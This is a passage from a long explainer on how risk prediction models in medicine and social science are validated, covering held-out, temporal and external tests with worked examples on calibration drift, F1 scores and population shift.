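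ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) reports that ALADYNOULLI outperformed traditional clinical scores at both one year and ten years. The researchers used complete histories to discover the signatures, but for prediction they used only what was on record at the time, which guards against leakage. For breast cancer within one year, the AUC was 0.782, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, an established breast cancer score. The Gail model was a weak baseline here, barely better than guessing. The one-year result may also partly reflect symptoms and tests already on record, and it is weak evidence about cancers that appear in year nine.

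Like most models in the field, these rely on old records. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that simulate how patients change over time. They screened 1,455 publications and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. They conclude that most work in the area is still retrospective, limited to one task, or not yet in clinical use.

### Predicting lives outside medicine

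Disease may be relatively easy to predict, because one illness often leads to another. Held-out tests on school, work, money and family life have produced weaker results.

The best-known early test was the Fragile Families Challenge. It used an American study of children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, which had collected thousands of facts about each family. The organisers gave research teams the data from birth to age 9 and some of the outcomes at age 15, and hid the rest of the outcomes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report that 160 teams built models for six outcomes, and that the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so the models tended to make large errors on the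 same families.

To find out why life outcomes are hard to predict, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, held long interviews with 40 families. One reason they identify is that consequential events happen after the data stop. The records here end at age 9, so no method can find later events in them.

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to whether the child had ever been suspended from school. They had more than 15,000 variables from birth to age 9 and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

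With so many models, there was a serious risk that one would score best by luck. To guard against this, the researchers divided the families into five parts and held out one part at a time. They used a second five-way split within the other four parts to choose the best model, then scored it on the held-out part. They did all of this on 2,121 families, half of the sample, and are keeping the other half for a single final run.

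They measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the training average for everyone. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative score is worse. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that for yes-or-no outcomes, R² is the proportional improvement in the Brier score over predicting that average.

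The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of them it was zero or below. A low R² doesn't always mean a model is useless, especially for uncommon events. Predictor A, the well-calibrated one in the invented group of 100 people, has an AUC of 0.72 but an R² of only 0.07, because its Brier score of 0.084 is only a little better than the 0.090 from giving everyone a 10% risk.

The model's small advantage over a simple baseline is harder to explain away. For each outcome, the baseline used only the most closely related variable. The chosen model's median gain in R² over this baseline was 0.01, and the baseline did better for 31% of the outcomes. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, which had a median R² of 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

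Some outcomes were much easier to predict than others. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's measured height and 0.53 for household income. For height, the complex model chosen had an R² 0.29 higher than that of a baseline using only the child's sex. But a model using only sex and height relative to other children at age 9 also reached 0.62, so the complex model's advantage apparently came mostly from the fact that tall nine-year-olds tend to become tall teenagers.

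A sample of 2,121 families is small for machine learning, and Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods instead of newer ones such as transformers, the architecture behind chatbots. Their results can't rule out that better models trained on more people would predict much more accurately.

### National registers and the Dutch birth contest

Life2vec used data on more people and a newer architecture, the transformer. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained it on Danish registers from 2008 to 2015. They turned each person's jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses into a sequence of events, much like words in a text. They randomly assigned 70% of the people to training, 15% to choosing settings and 15% to the final test.

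The main task was to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. The researchers scored the predictions with a type of correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the alternatives, which included life tables and other neural networks, but most of the uncertainty remained. The researchers looked at five people who died although the model had placed them among those likely to survive. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

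A Dutch contest called PreFer later tested whether such methods had a general advantage. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. Some used a survey about people's health, values and plans. Others used government registers covering the whole population, with about 4 million people in the training data. When splitting the data, the organisers kept each household together, along with married or registered partners who lived apart. They still found one possible source of leakage in how the statistics office identifies unmarried couples who live together.

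The contest scored yes-or-no predictions with F1, which is 1 for a perfect model. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted births that happened, with recall, the share of actual parents whom the model identified. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%. Among 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The model would pick out about 175 people, and 96 of them would be actual parents. F1 is twice the number of correct picks divided by the sum of all picks and all actual parents, which here is 2 × 96 / (175 + 150), or 0.59.

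| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| F1 from predicting a child for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| F1 from basic demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 from stated plans to have children | not available | 0.64 |
| Best F1 in the contest | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The winning models in both parts of the contest combined many decision trees, a well-established method. On the register data, a version of life2vec and a large language model given life histories as ordinary text both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner's 0.59. The best register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people.

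Sivak and colleagues point out that the best models scored three times as high as a simple demographic baseline, which used facts such as age, partnership and existing children. The comparison favors the models because the baseline predicted a child only when the probability was above 50%, which few people reach when 15% have one, while several teams adjusted their threshold to get the highest F1. Predicting a child for everyone would have beaten the baseline, as the table shows. F1 depends on such choices and doesn't measure calibration, so it isn't a good measure for someone who wants to know whether her risk is 12% or 20%.

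Survey answers about whether and when people wanted a child provided a stronger baseline, and were more useful for prediction than decades of administrative records. These answers alone gave an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted models did better. Two leading models became much worse when the researchers removed these answers.

The survey's lead over the registers is smaller than the F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59 suggest, because many people had dropped out of the survey. Of 6,877 eligible members, only 1,382 had a known outcome. When the researchers used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the training data, the share of people with a new child fell to 15%, and the best survey model's F1 fell to 0.68. When they also lowered the share of people with a new child in the held-out group, F1 fell to 0.63. The survey test had only 395 held-out people, so the 95% interval around the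 original 0.76 is wide, from 0.68 to 0.83. But when the researchers compared the best survey and register models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error.

### How much of the error was chance

The ceiling in the table is an estimate of the best F1 that anyone could achieve. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership and a wish for a child within three years affected a person's chance of having one. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child started trying at once and kept trying. The simulation then determined at random the month of conception, whether the pregnancy led to a live birth, and whether contraception failed for those who didn't want a child. The researchers fitted a model to the simulated people using all three characteristics, so its errors came only from the randomness built into the simulation.

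The ceiling depends on how many births result from failed contraception. If 1% do, it is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If 17% do, which is the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, it is 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the registers. The researchers consider even these ceilings generous, because the simulation leaves out people who change their minds, separate or delay having children. However, better medical data might make it possible to predict who conceives quickly, which would raise the ceiling.

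In either case, the best models are well below the ceiling. The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, while the ceiling model identified between 83% and 99%. Bad luck in conception and pregnancy explains only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from missing information, weak methods, or chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. The simulation can't distinguish between these causes.

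### The same years on both sides of the split

In an ordinary held-out test, the hidden people live through the same years as the people in the training data. Suppose that 10% of the people who joined a database in 2000 had a heart attack within ten years, and that the risk for new entrants then fell by 4% a year, roughly the decline that Pate and colleagues found in English records. A model trained on half of the 2000 entrants would predict an average risk of 10%, which would match the rate in the hidden half and give an O:E ratio of 1.0. For people who joined in 2010, the risk would be 10% × 0.96¹⁰, or 6.6%, so the same model's ratio would be 0.66. Hiding a million of the 2000 entrants instead of a thousand would make the 1.0 more precise but would not detect the later fall in risk.

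This problem is harder to spot in life2vec and PreFer, because both used a cut-off date. Life2vec's records ended in 2015 and the deaths it predicted came in the next four years, as in a real forecast. But the model learned from other Danes' deaths in those same four years. Anyone training it on 1 January 2016 would have had to use an older period, such as records up to 2011 and deaths from 2012 to 2015, and hope that the patterns still held. PreFer's models likewise learned from births between 2021 and 2023 to predict other births in those years.

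Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge that their test was easier than real use for this reason. A poor result in a held-out test is therefore more decisive than a good one. If thousands of models improve on a single variable by only 0.01 when the hidden people come from the same study and the same years, the same data and methods are unlikely to do better ten years later. A good result, such as Delphi-2M's 0.70 with a ten-year gap, shows that old records contain patterns that hold for people outside the training data and add predictive information beyond age and sex. Those patterns may not hold if treatments, habits or ways of keeping records change after the last record. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating their contest on later groups of Dutch residents, which would show whether births are becoming easier or harder to predict.

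## Temporal validation on people who came later

For temporal validation, a developer picks a date in the past, builds the model as if that date were today, and tests it on people who entered the data later. If disease rates then changed, the test will show the errors that patients and doctors would have faced. It has four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as 1 January 2010.
2. Train the model on people who entered before the cut-off, ignoring everything that happened to them after it.
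3. Freeze the model and predict outcomes for people who entered from the cut-off onwards, using only facts on record at entry.
4. Follow these people through the records to the horizon and compare the predictions with what happened.

An easy mistake in step 2 is to choose the right people but keep all of their follow-up. Suppose a man joined in 2007 and had a heart attack in 2012. At the start of 2010 he had gone three years without one, and the training data must show only that. If the developer leaves the heart attack in, the model learns from the years it is about to predict.

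### Five-year heart risk in England

Pate and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on the records of 3.86 million English patients who joined between 1998 and 2015. They trained the model on the roughly 3.05 million who joined before 2010, with follow-up cut off at the start of 2010, and tested it on the other 803,000. The model used QRISK3's predictors but predicted only five years ahead, because the records stopped at the end of 2015.

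The researchers sorted patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compared each group's average prediction with its Kaplan-Meier risk. The two agreed well for patients who joined before 2010, but the predictions were much too high for those who joined later. The later patients were younger (the women's average age was 37, compared with 45 before 2010) and had fewer illnesses. These differences don't explain the error, because the model included age and illness and should already have given the later patients lower risks.

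A random split would have missed this, because the hidden patients would have lived through the same years as the rest. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) add in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there is little overfitting to detect in a large sample, so a group hidden at random provides no new information. Pate and colleagues used a random split in their 2019 study of ten-year risk, and the c-statistic gave little sign of the trend. But in a population from 2016, the fall in disease over time was enough to move 56% of the patients who were above the 10% statin threshold below it.

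For the 2020 test, the researchers built a second version of the model with the entry date as an extra predictor, so that it could estimate how fast risk was falling among the pre-2010 patients and extend that decline to later years. This reduced the average predicted five-year risk in the test group by about a third, from 1.284% to 0.826% in women and from 1.911% to 1.274% in men. The reduction is plausible, because a decline of 4% a year, the rate in the 2019 study, compounds to 34% over ten years. The lower predictions were much closer to the observed risks, although they were somewhat too low in the second-highest risk group.

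The second model did well because the decline continued after 2010. The training data didn't guarantee this, and the test can't show why the rate fell. Statins started after entry explain little of it, but other medicines or healthier habits may have contributed. Changes in record-keeping may also have played a part, since English family doctors are paid for recording certain things, which can alter how often a diagnosis appears. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because many of the events came from hospital and death records. The predictor data also changed, with smoking status missing for 41% of the men who joined before 2010 and only 10% of those who joined later. The researchers filled these gaps with estimates, and some of the error may come from those estimates.

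Regular retraining reduces this kind of error but doesn't remove it. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues explain in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) that when an outcome becomes steadily more or less common, a model fitted to several years of data will be calibrated to the middle of those years. QRISK3's data covered 18 years. If risk fell by 4% a year throughout such a period, the model would be about nine years out of date when it was finished, and its predictions for new patients would be roughly 44% too high. Retraining it every year on the latest 18 years of data would still leave it about nine years out of date.

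### Heart surgery and kidney injury

Models with short horizons are much easier to check over time. Deaths in hospital after heart surgery are usually known within weeks, so ten years of records allow repeated tests of EuroSCORE. Van Calster and colleagues summarize the results for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. In 2011, the average predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths roughly halved, to 0.37, while the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

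The predictions rose because the patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. Meanwhile, improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare made the score out of date. These improvements may also have brought in more patients with high scores by making surgeons more willing to operate on them.

A replacement, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2012 and also overestimates risk. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* reports that the O:E ratio for 103,404 Dutch operations ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods. Some of that variation is chance, since each period includes only a modest number of deaths. The AUC was again high, at 0.82 to 0.89.

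These scores are regression formulas, and a more flexible model might hold up better. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues tested this on patients in American veterans' hospitals. They used admissions from 2003 to build seven models of the risk of kidney injury during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, one was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and one was a neural network. They tested all seven on admissions from each of the next nine years.

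Over that time, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model's average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, its O:E ratio would have dropped to 0.81. All seven models overestimated risk, and the overestimation grew from year to year in the regressions but stayed small and fairly stable in the random forest and the neural network. The AUC stayed at about 0.75 for every model.

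This is an advantage for the machine-learning models, but simpler methods can sometimes match it. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeats the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, though every method drifted somewhat. The penalty limits how heavily the model relies on any one predictor, which may explain why changes in the mix of patients affected it less.

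In all of these hospital studies, the models' rankings of patients stayed accurate much longer than their risk estimates did. This makes sense when better care lowers nearly everyone's risk by a similar proportion, because the order of the patients stays the same. A hospital could use an old model for years to pick the tenth of patients at highest risk for extra monitoring, but a doctor who treats patients above a fixed risk threshold could not rely on it for that long.

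### Level and weights

A logistic regression calculates a person's risk like this:

log-odds of the event = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are facts about the person, such as age or whether she has diabetes. Each b is a weight for how much one of those facts raises or lowers the risk, and a sets the overall level. If only a has changed since the model was built, every prediction is off in the same direction, but the model still ranks people in the right order. If the weights have changed, the model may also rank people wrongly.

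The regression that gives the calibration slope can help distinguish the two kinds of drift. A slope near 1 with an intercept away from 0 suggests a change in level, while a slope well away from 1 suggests that the weights no longer fit.

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, looked for both kinds in 25,344 admissions to intensive-care units in the Polish region of Silesia between 2010 and 2020. They first tested 48 facts recorded about each patient and found that, for 22 of them, the link with death in the unit had changed over the decade. Circulatory failure on admission, for example, multiplied the odds of death by 3.0 in the earliest fifth of admissions and by 4.8 in the latest fifth.

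Some of these changes arose because the mix of participating hospitals changed. The number of units submitting data fell from 29 to 15, and a regional cancer unit supplied a growing share of the patients. Over the same period, cancer went from having almost no link with death to being associated with less than half the odds of death. Treatment for cancer patients may have improved, or the cancer unit may have been admitting people who were less ill. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units, the changes for cancer and ten other facts were no longer statistically significant. Only six of the 22 changes remained after separate adjustments for the unit and for the patient's other recorded conditions.

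The researchers then combined 37 of the facts in one model and tested it with a moving cut-off, training it on the first fifth of admissions and testing it on the second, then training it on the first two fifths and testing it on the third, and so on. The AUC on the later patients was between 0.75 and 0.80 each time, and the slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19, so the weights still worked reasonably well together. In the last test, the model overestimated deaths, predicting that 44.4% of patients would die when 40.5% did. The intercept was −0.204, which means that patients given a 50% risk had an actual risk of about 45%.

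Liberski and colleagues conclude that periodic correction of the level would be enough over ten years. This goes slightly beyond what they tested, because they retrained the model before each new period and made no predictions for patients admitted more than about three years after the training data ended. A slope near 1 also doesn't guarantee accurate risks for patients with a particular condition. As the researchers note, some individual weights moved in opposite directions, and such changes can cancel out across the whole group.

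In credit scoring, too, most of the error was in the overall level of the predictions. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that predictions for a later period missed the observed rates by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Rescaling the predictions reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points, though a lender couldn't have done this at the time because the rescaling used the later outcomes.

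### Arrests in Chicago

Predictions about people's behaviour may be more exposed to changes in the weights. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used a long-running study of 1,057 children from Chicago neighbourhoods. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger cohort in the mid-1990s. The researchers trained models on the older cohort to predict whether a person would be arrested between ages 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger cohort.

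A model using six well-known risk factors, including sex, self-control and family poverty, overestimated the younger cohort's chance of arrest by about 89%. A larger model with 35 facts about each person overestimated it by about 56%. These figures come from fitting a straight line through zero to the predictions and the actual arrests. For the smaller model, the line's slope was 0.53, meaning about 53 arrests for every 100 predicted. This slope is therefore closer to an O:E ratio than to the calibration slope used elsewhere.

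The overestimate appeared among Black, Latino and white participants. It shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers added to the models whether each person had already been arrested at 17 or 18. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police priorities, made almost no difference. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the fall in arrests about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing.

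The ranking got worse as well. The AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the smaller model and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the larger one. Some of this may be ordinary overfitting, because the older cohort had also supplied the training data. But when the researchers fitted the smaller model again to the younger cohort, several of the weights were very different:

| Fact about the participant | Weight in the older cohort | Weight in the younger cohort |
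|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Single parent or carer | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Parent or carer a first-generation immigrant | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| Overall level (a) | −0.77 | −1.70 |

A positive weight raises the predicted chance of arrest. Being male and having low self-control each had about the same weight in both cohorts. Having an immigrant parent went from lowering the prediction to raising it, and having a single parent came to matter much more. The change in the weight for poverty could be due to chance. Lowering all the predictions would therefore correct the average for the younger cohort, but the model would still rate children of immigrants as less likely than average to be arrested when they no longer were.

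Montana and colleagues also compared the top quarter of people as ranked by a model trained on the older cohort with the top quarter as ranked by a model trained on the younger one. On average, only 53% of the people matched, when chance would give 25%. They attribute the mismatch to social change, because different methods trained on the older cohort agreed with one another much better. But the mismatch could also come from training the models on small samples of different people. Two such models can disagree considerably even when nothing has changed, whereas the methods that agreed had all learned from the same people.

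Errors like these can last for years. New York City's tool for predicting whether defendants would return to court dated from 2003, and the city used it without an update until 2020.

### The need for twenty years of data

Most of the tests above had horizons of days, weeks or a few years. For ten-year predictions, the same design needs about twenty years of records. A test that ends in December 2026 needs a model frozen by December 2016, and that model can learn complete ten-year outcomes only from people who entered by December 2006.

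Pate and colleagues had 18 years of records. A ten-year test would have required patients who joined by the start of 2006, leaving only 1998 to 2005 for training, which is too short to observe a complete ten-year outcome. They shortened the horizon to five years instead, and Delphi-2M's forward tests used a single year. These shorter tests are useful, but they don't show how a prediction performs in years six to ten, when treatments and habits have had the most time to change.

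Collins and colleagues advise against using a temporal split while building a model, because holding data back makes the model less reliable. A temporal split holds back the most recent patients, who are probably the most like future patients. The developer can retrain on all the data after the test, but this produces a new model that hasn't been tested on later patients.

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classifies temporal validation as a weak form of validation. The later patients often come from the same hospitals or practices as the earlier ones, with the same ways of recording a diagnosis, so the test may miss problems that would appear elsewhere.

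Even a twenty-year test measures only how the world changed during those twenty years. The Chicago models failed because arrests fell sharply from the 1990s onwards, and Montana and colleagues note that many of those trends have since levelled off or reversed. A model trained on the younger cohort could now underestimate the chance of arrest. Similarly, if a developer assumes that heart disease risk will keep falling by 4% a year but it stays flat, the predictions will be a third too low after ten years, with an O:E ratio of 1.5.

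## External validation in other populations

Temporal validation can miss errors caused by local habits, because the later patients usually come from the same hospitals or practices. External validation can catch these errors by testing the model on people from elsewhere, as in Delphi-2M's test on Danish data.

A good result in a second place doesn't show that the model will work in a third. Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that no prediction model is ever "validated", because patients and measurement methods vary between places and over time, so each test describes one setting in one period. They criticise researchers who declare a model valid because its c-statistic is above 0.7 or 0.8, a rule with no scientific basis. They also question journals that require "an external validation" with every new model, since developers may then report only a setting where the model did well.

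### How places differ

Even hospitals of the same type can have quite different patients. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the average age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% at other hospitals. Every model in the study ranked patients better at the specialist centres, with AUCs of 0.90–0.95 compared with 0.85–0.93 elsewhere.

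Clinicians also record the same fact differently. In another study, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours and noted whether each was using hormonal therapy. The share recorded as users ranged from about 0% to 20% across clinicians. Those with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and the group disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses hormonal therapy as a predictor would give the same woman different risks depending on which clinician she saw.

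Better measurements can make predictions worse. If a model was trained on single, hurried blood pressure readings, random error in those readings would have weakened the apparent link between blood pressure and heart disease, and the model would give blood pressure too little weight. At a clinic that averages several careful readings, the model's predictions would differ too little between patients with high and low blood pressure.

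Image-based models can rely on patterns specific to local practice without anyone noticing. Van Calster and colleagues cite a neural network for hip fractures developed using 17,587 X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on held-out X-rays. When its developers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, its manufacturer and the priority of the doctor's order, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

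Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from facts about the patient and the hospital's routine. At a hospital with only one scanner, the model would have fewer of those clues. But its AUC wouldn't necessarily be as low as 0.52, because the matching also removed useful information such as age.

### What a new site can expect

Van Calster and colleagues still want external validation, but at many sites, so that staff at a new site can use the spread of results to judge what to expect. Statisticians express this expectation as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the result at a new site 95% of the time. A confidence interval is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty about the average across sites.

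If the average result is m, the prediction interval is roughly

m ± 2√(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true results across sites, and s is the standard error of the average. Testing at more sites reduces s but not τ, so the interval stays wide if the true results differ widely. For O:E ratios, statisticians usually calculate the interval on a log scale, which treats 0.5 and 2 as equally far from 1.

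The COVID-19 model with an average O:E ratio of 0.65 had a wide prediction interval for the ratio, from 0.23 to 1.89, based on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. If the model predicted an average risk of death of 20% at a new hospital, the actual death rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 38%. The hospital couldn't safely lower all the predictions to match the average ratio, because they might already be too low for its patients.

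Other parts of the result are more useful to a new hospital. The prediction interval for the calibration slope was 0.34 to 0.66, entirely below 1, so the hospital could be fairly confident that the predicted risks would be too extreme, even without knowing whether they would be too high or too low on average. The interval for the AUC was 0.63 to 0.87, so the ranking could be anything from weak to good.

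Developers with data from several sites can estimate how much a model's performance varies between sites before anyone else uses it. They leave out one site, train on the others, test on the site they left out, and repeat this for every site. The resulting interval is a guide only to places that resemble those sites, and it is a poor guide to later years. For example, differences between hospitals in 2001 wouldn't have shown how inaccurate EuroSCORE would be by 2011.

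### Three kinds of population shift

The right response to a poor result depends on what changed. Let X be the facts on record when someone makes a prediction, and Y be whether the event happens within ten years. P(Y|X) is then the risk among people with the same recorded facts. A population can differ from the original in three basic ways:

- **Who is assessed:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.
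- **How common the outcome is:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. People who have the event have the same mix of traits as before, and so do people who don't.
- **How traits lead to outcomes:** P(Y|X) changes, so people with the same recorded facts have a different risk.

Imagine a model built in a town of 1,000 people, 200 of whom have diabetes. It predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years for people with diabetes and 5% for everyone else, and both figures are correct for that town. The table shows what happens when doctors use the model in three other towns of the same size.

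| Town | People with diabetes | Real risk with / without diabetes | Heart attacks in ten years | Predicted heart attacks | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | 200 | 20% / 5% | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| More diabetes: P(X) changes | 500 | 20% / 5% | 125 | 125 | 1.0 |
| Heart attacks half as common: P(Y) changes | 187 | 10.7% / 2.5% | 40 | 78 | 0.51 |
| Better diabetes care: P(Y\|X) changes | 200 | 10% / 5% | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |

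In the town with more diabetes, the model stays calibrated because it predicts the right risk for each kind of person, but its AUC can still change. For example, in a clinic where everyone has diabetes, the model would predict a 20% risk for everyone, which is correct on average, but its AUC would be 0.5.

This effect partly explains why AUC usually falls when researchers test a model elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues report on a study of 104 cardiovascular models, whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in outside data. The outside data came from clinical trials, whose participants tend to resemble one another and are therefore harder to rank. Adjusting for the difference in patients raised the outside median to 0.68. About a third of the fall therefore came from the mix of patients, and the rest must have other causes, such as overfitting or a change in P(Y|X).

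If P(X|Y) stays the same in the town where heart attacks are half as common, everyone's odds fall by the same factor. The overall rate drops from 8% to 4%, so the factor is (0.04/0.96) / (0.08/0.92), or 0.48. A 20% risk has odds of 0.25, which become 0.12, a risk of 10.7%. A statistician who knew the town's overall rate could correct every prediction without knowing which residents had heart attacks. The assumption about P(X|Y) is more plausible in diagnosis, where a disease produces the recorded symptoms, than in a ten-year forecast.

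The predictions are harder to correct in the town with better diabetes care, because they are too high only for people with diabetes. Cutting every prediction by a quarter, to match the town's O:E ratio of 0.75, would correct the total but leave the predictions for both groups wrong. People with diabetes would be given a predicted risk of 15% when their real risk is 10%, and everyone else would be given 3.75% when theirs is 5%.

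### Reweighting old records

If only P(X) differs, a developer can use old records to estimate how a model would perform in a new population. Each record gets a weight equal to how common that kind of person is in the new population, divided by how common it was in the old one:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

For the town where half the people have diabetes, each old record of someone with diabetes gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and every other record gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The original town had 40 heart attacks in each group. After weighting, the 40 among people with diabetes count as 100 and the other 40 count as 25. The total of 125 is correct, and the developer needed only the rate of diabetes from the new town.

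Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because the estimate then depends heavily on a few records. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 640, so the 1,000 weighted records provide about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. If the new town has many people over 90 and the old records contain none, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

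Now suppose the new town also has better diabetes care, which halves the risk for people with diabetes to 10%. It will have 50 heart attacks among people with diabetes and 25 among the rest, or 75 in all. Reweighting the old records still gives 125, because weights based on diabetes change how much each person with diabetes counts but not the 20% heart attack rate among them. The reweighted test would show an O:E ratio of 1.0 when the real ratio in the new town is 0.6. Researchers need outcomes from the new town to find this error.

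### PREVENT in younger adults

PREVENT was externally validated in an unusually large sample, which *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* puts at 3.33 million people from 21 datasets. In *Advancing Risk Prediction for Cardiovascular Disease*, Khan and Shah (2025) describe the calibration as excellent in every racial and ethnic group studied. Khan was also the first author of the paper that introduced the equations. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs* calls PREVENT "validated" for adults aged 30–79 without a history of cardiovascular disease. American guidelines have since adopted it. The commentary *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* reports that PREVENT has replaced the older Pooled Cohort Equations for that age group.

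In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues (2026) later applied the equations to 161,202 members of a Californian health system aged 30 to 39 in 2008–09, and followed them for up to ten years. The equations predicted only 54% of the observed risk among non-Hispanic Black participants, an O:E ratio of about 1.85. The ratio was between 0.93 and 1.04 in the other groups, although the 95% intervals were wide and all extended to at least 1.5.

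PREVENT ranked Black participants by risk at least as well as it ranked other groups, with a c-statistic of 0.72 compared with 0.68 to 0.72. But treatment thresholds depend on the level of risk. The 2026 guideline classes a ten-year risk below 3% as low and a risk from 3% to just under 5% as borderline. It uses PREVENT's estimate for heart attacks and strokes, which excludes heart failure and was again about half the observed risk in Black participants. If that ratio held at every level, a Black patient with a predicted risk of 2% would have a real risk of nearly 4% and belong in the borderline band.

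This looks like a difference in P(Y|X), since people with the same recorded facts had different risks. PREVENT leaves out race by design. An optional version adds a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, but it made almost no difference. Gauen and colleagues suggest that an area average misses much of an individual's hardship, such as low income or poor access to care.

The study has weaknesses that could have affected the size of the error. Only about a quarter of the health system's members aged 20 to 39 without known cardiovascular disease had all the measurements that PREVENT needs, within the permitted ranges. Young adults who have had blood tests may be less healthy than those who haven't. Participants were followed for about seven years on average, and there were 203 events among the Black participants. Other tests, covering the full age range from 30 to 79, found smaller differences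 between racial groups. Most events in such tests occur in older people, so an error confined to people in their thirties could easily go unnoticed.

Gauen and colleagues also tested PREVENT on 80,978 people aged 20 to 29, who are younger than the people it was designed for. It again underestimated risk in Black participants. Good overall accuracy in a broad category can also hide errors in the groups within it. Kaiser Permanente's *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities* reports that PREVENT predicted well overall in Asian and Pacific Islander adults, but its accuracy differed between Asian ethnic groups.

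Whether PREVENT is better than the equations it replaced depends on what is being predicted. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT had better discrimination and calibration for cardiovascular deaths over ten years in a nationally representative sample. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that the older equations overestimated risk in the whole study population. Among people who hadn't taken statins, however, the older equations were close to the observed risk and PREVENT's estimates were too low. The older equations may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to start a statin, even though PREVENT is closer to what happens under ordinary care.

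The prediction horizon also matters, especially for young adults. Khan and Shah note that nearly half of adults with a low ten-year risk have a high 30-year risk. PREVENT estimates both, but Gauen and colleagues could test only the ten-year estimate because their records covered at most 15 years. An equation that is accurate at ten years could still be wrong at 30, because a small yearly error has much longer to build up.

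### Judging similarity to the target population

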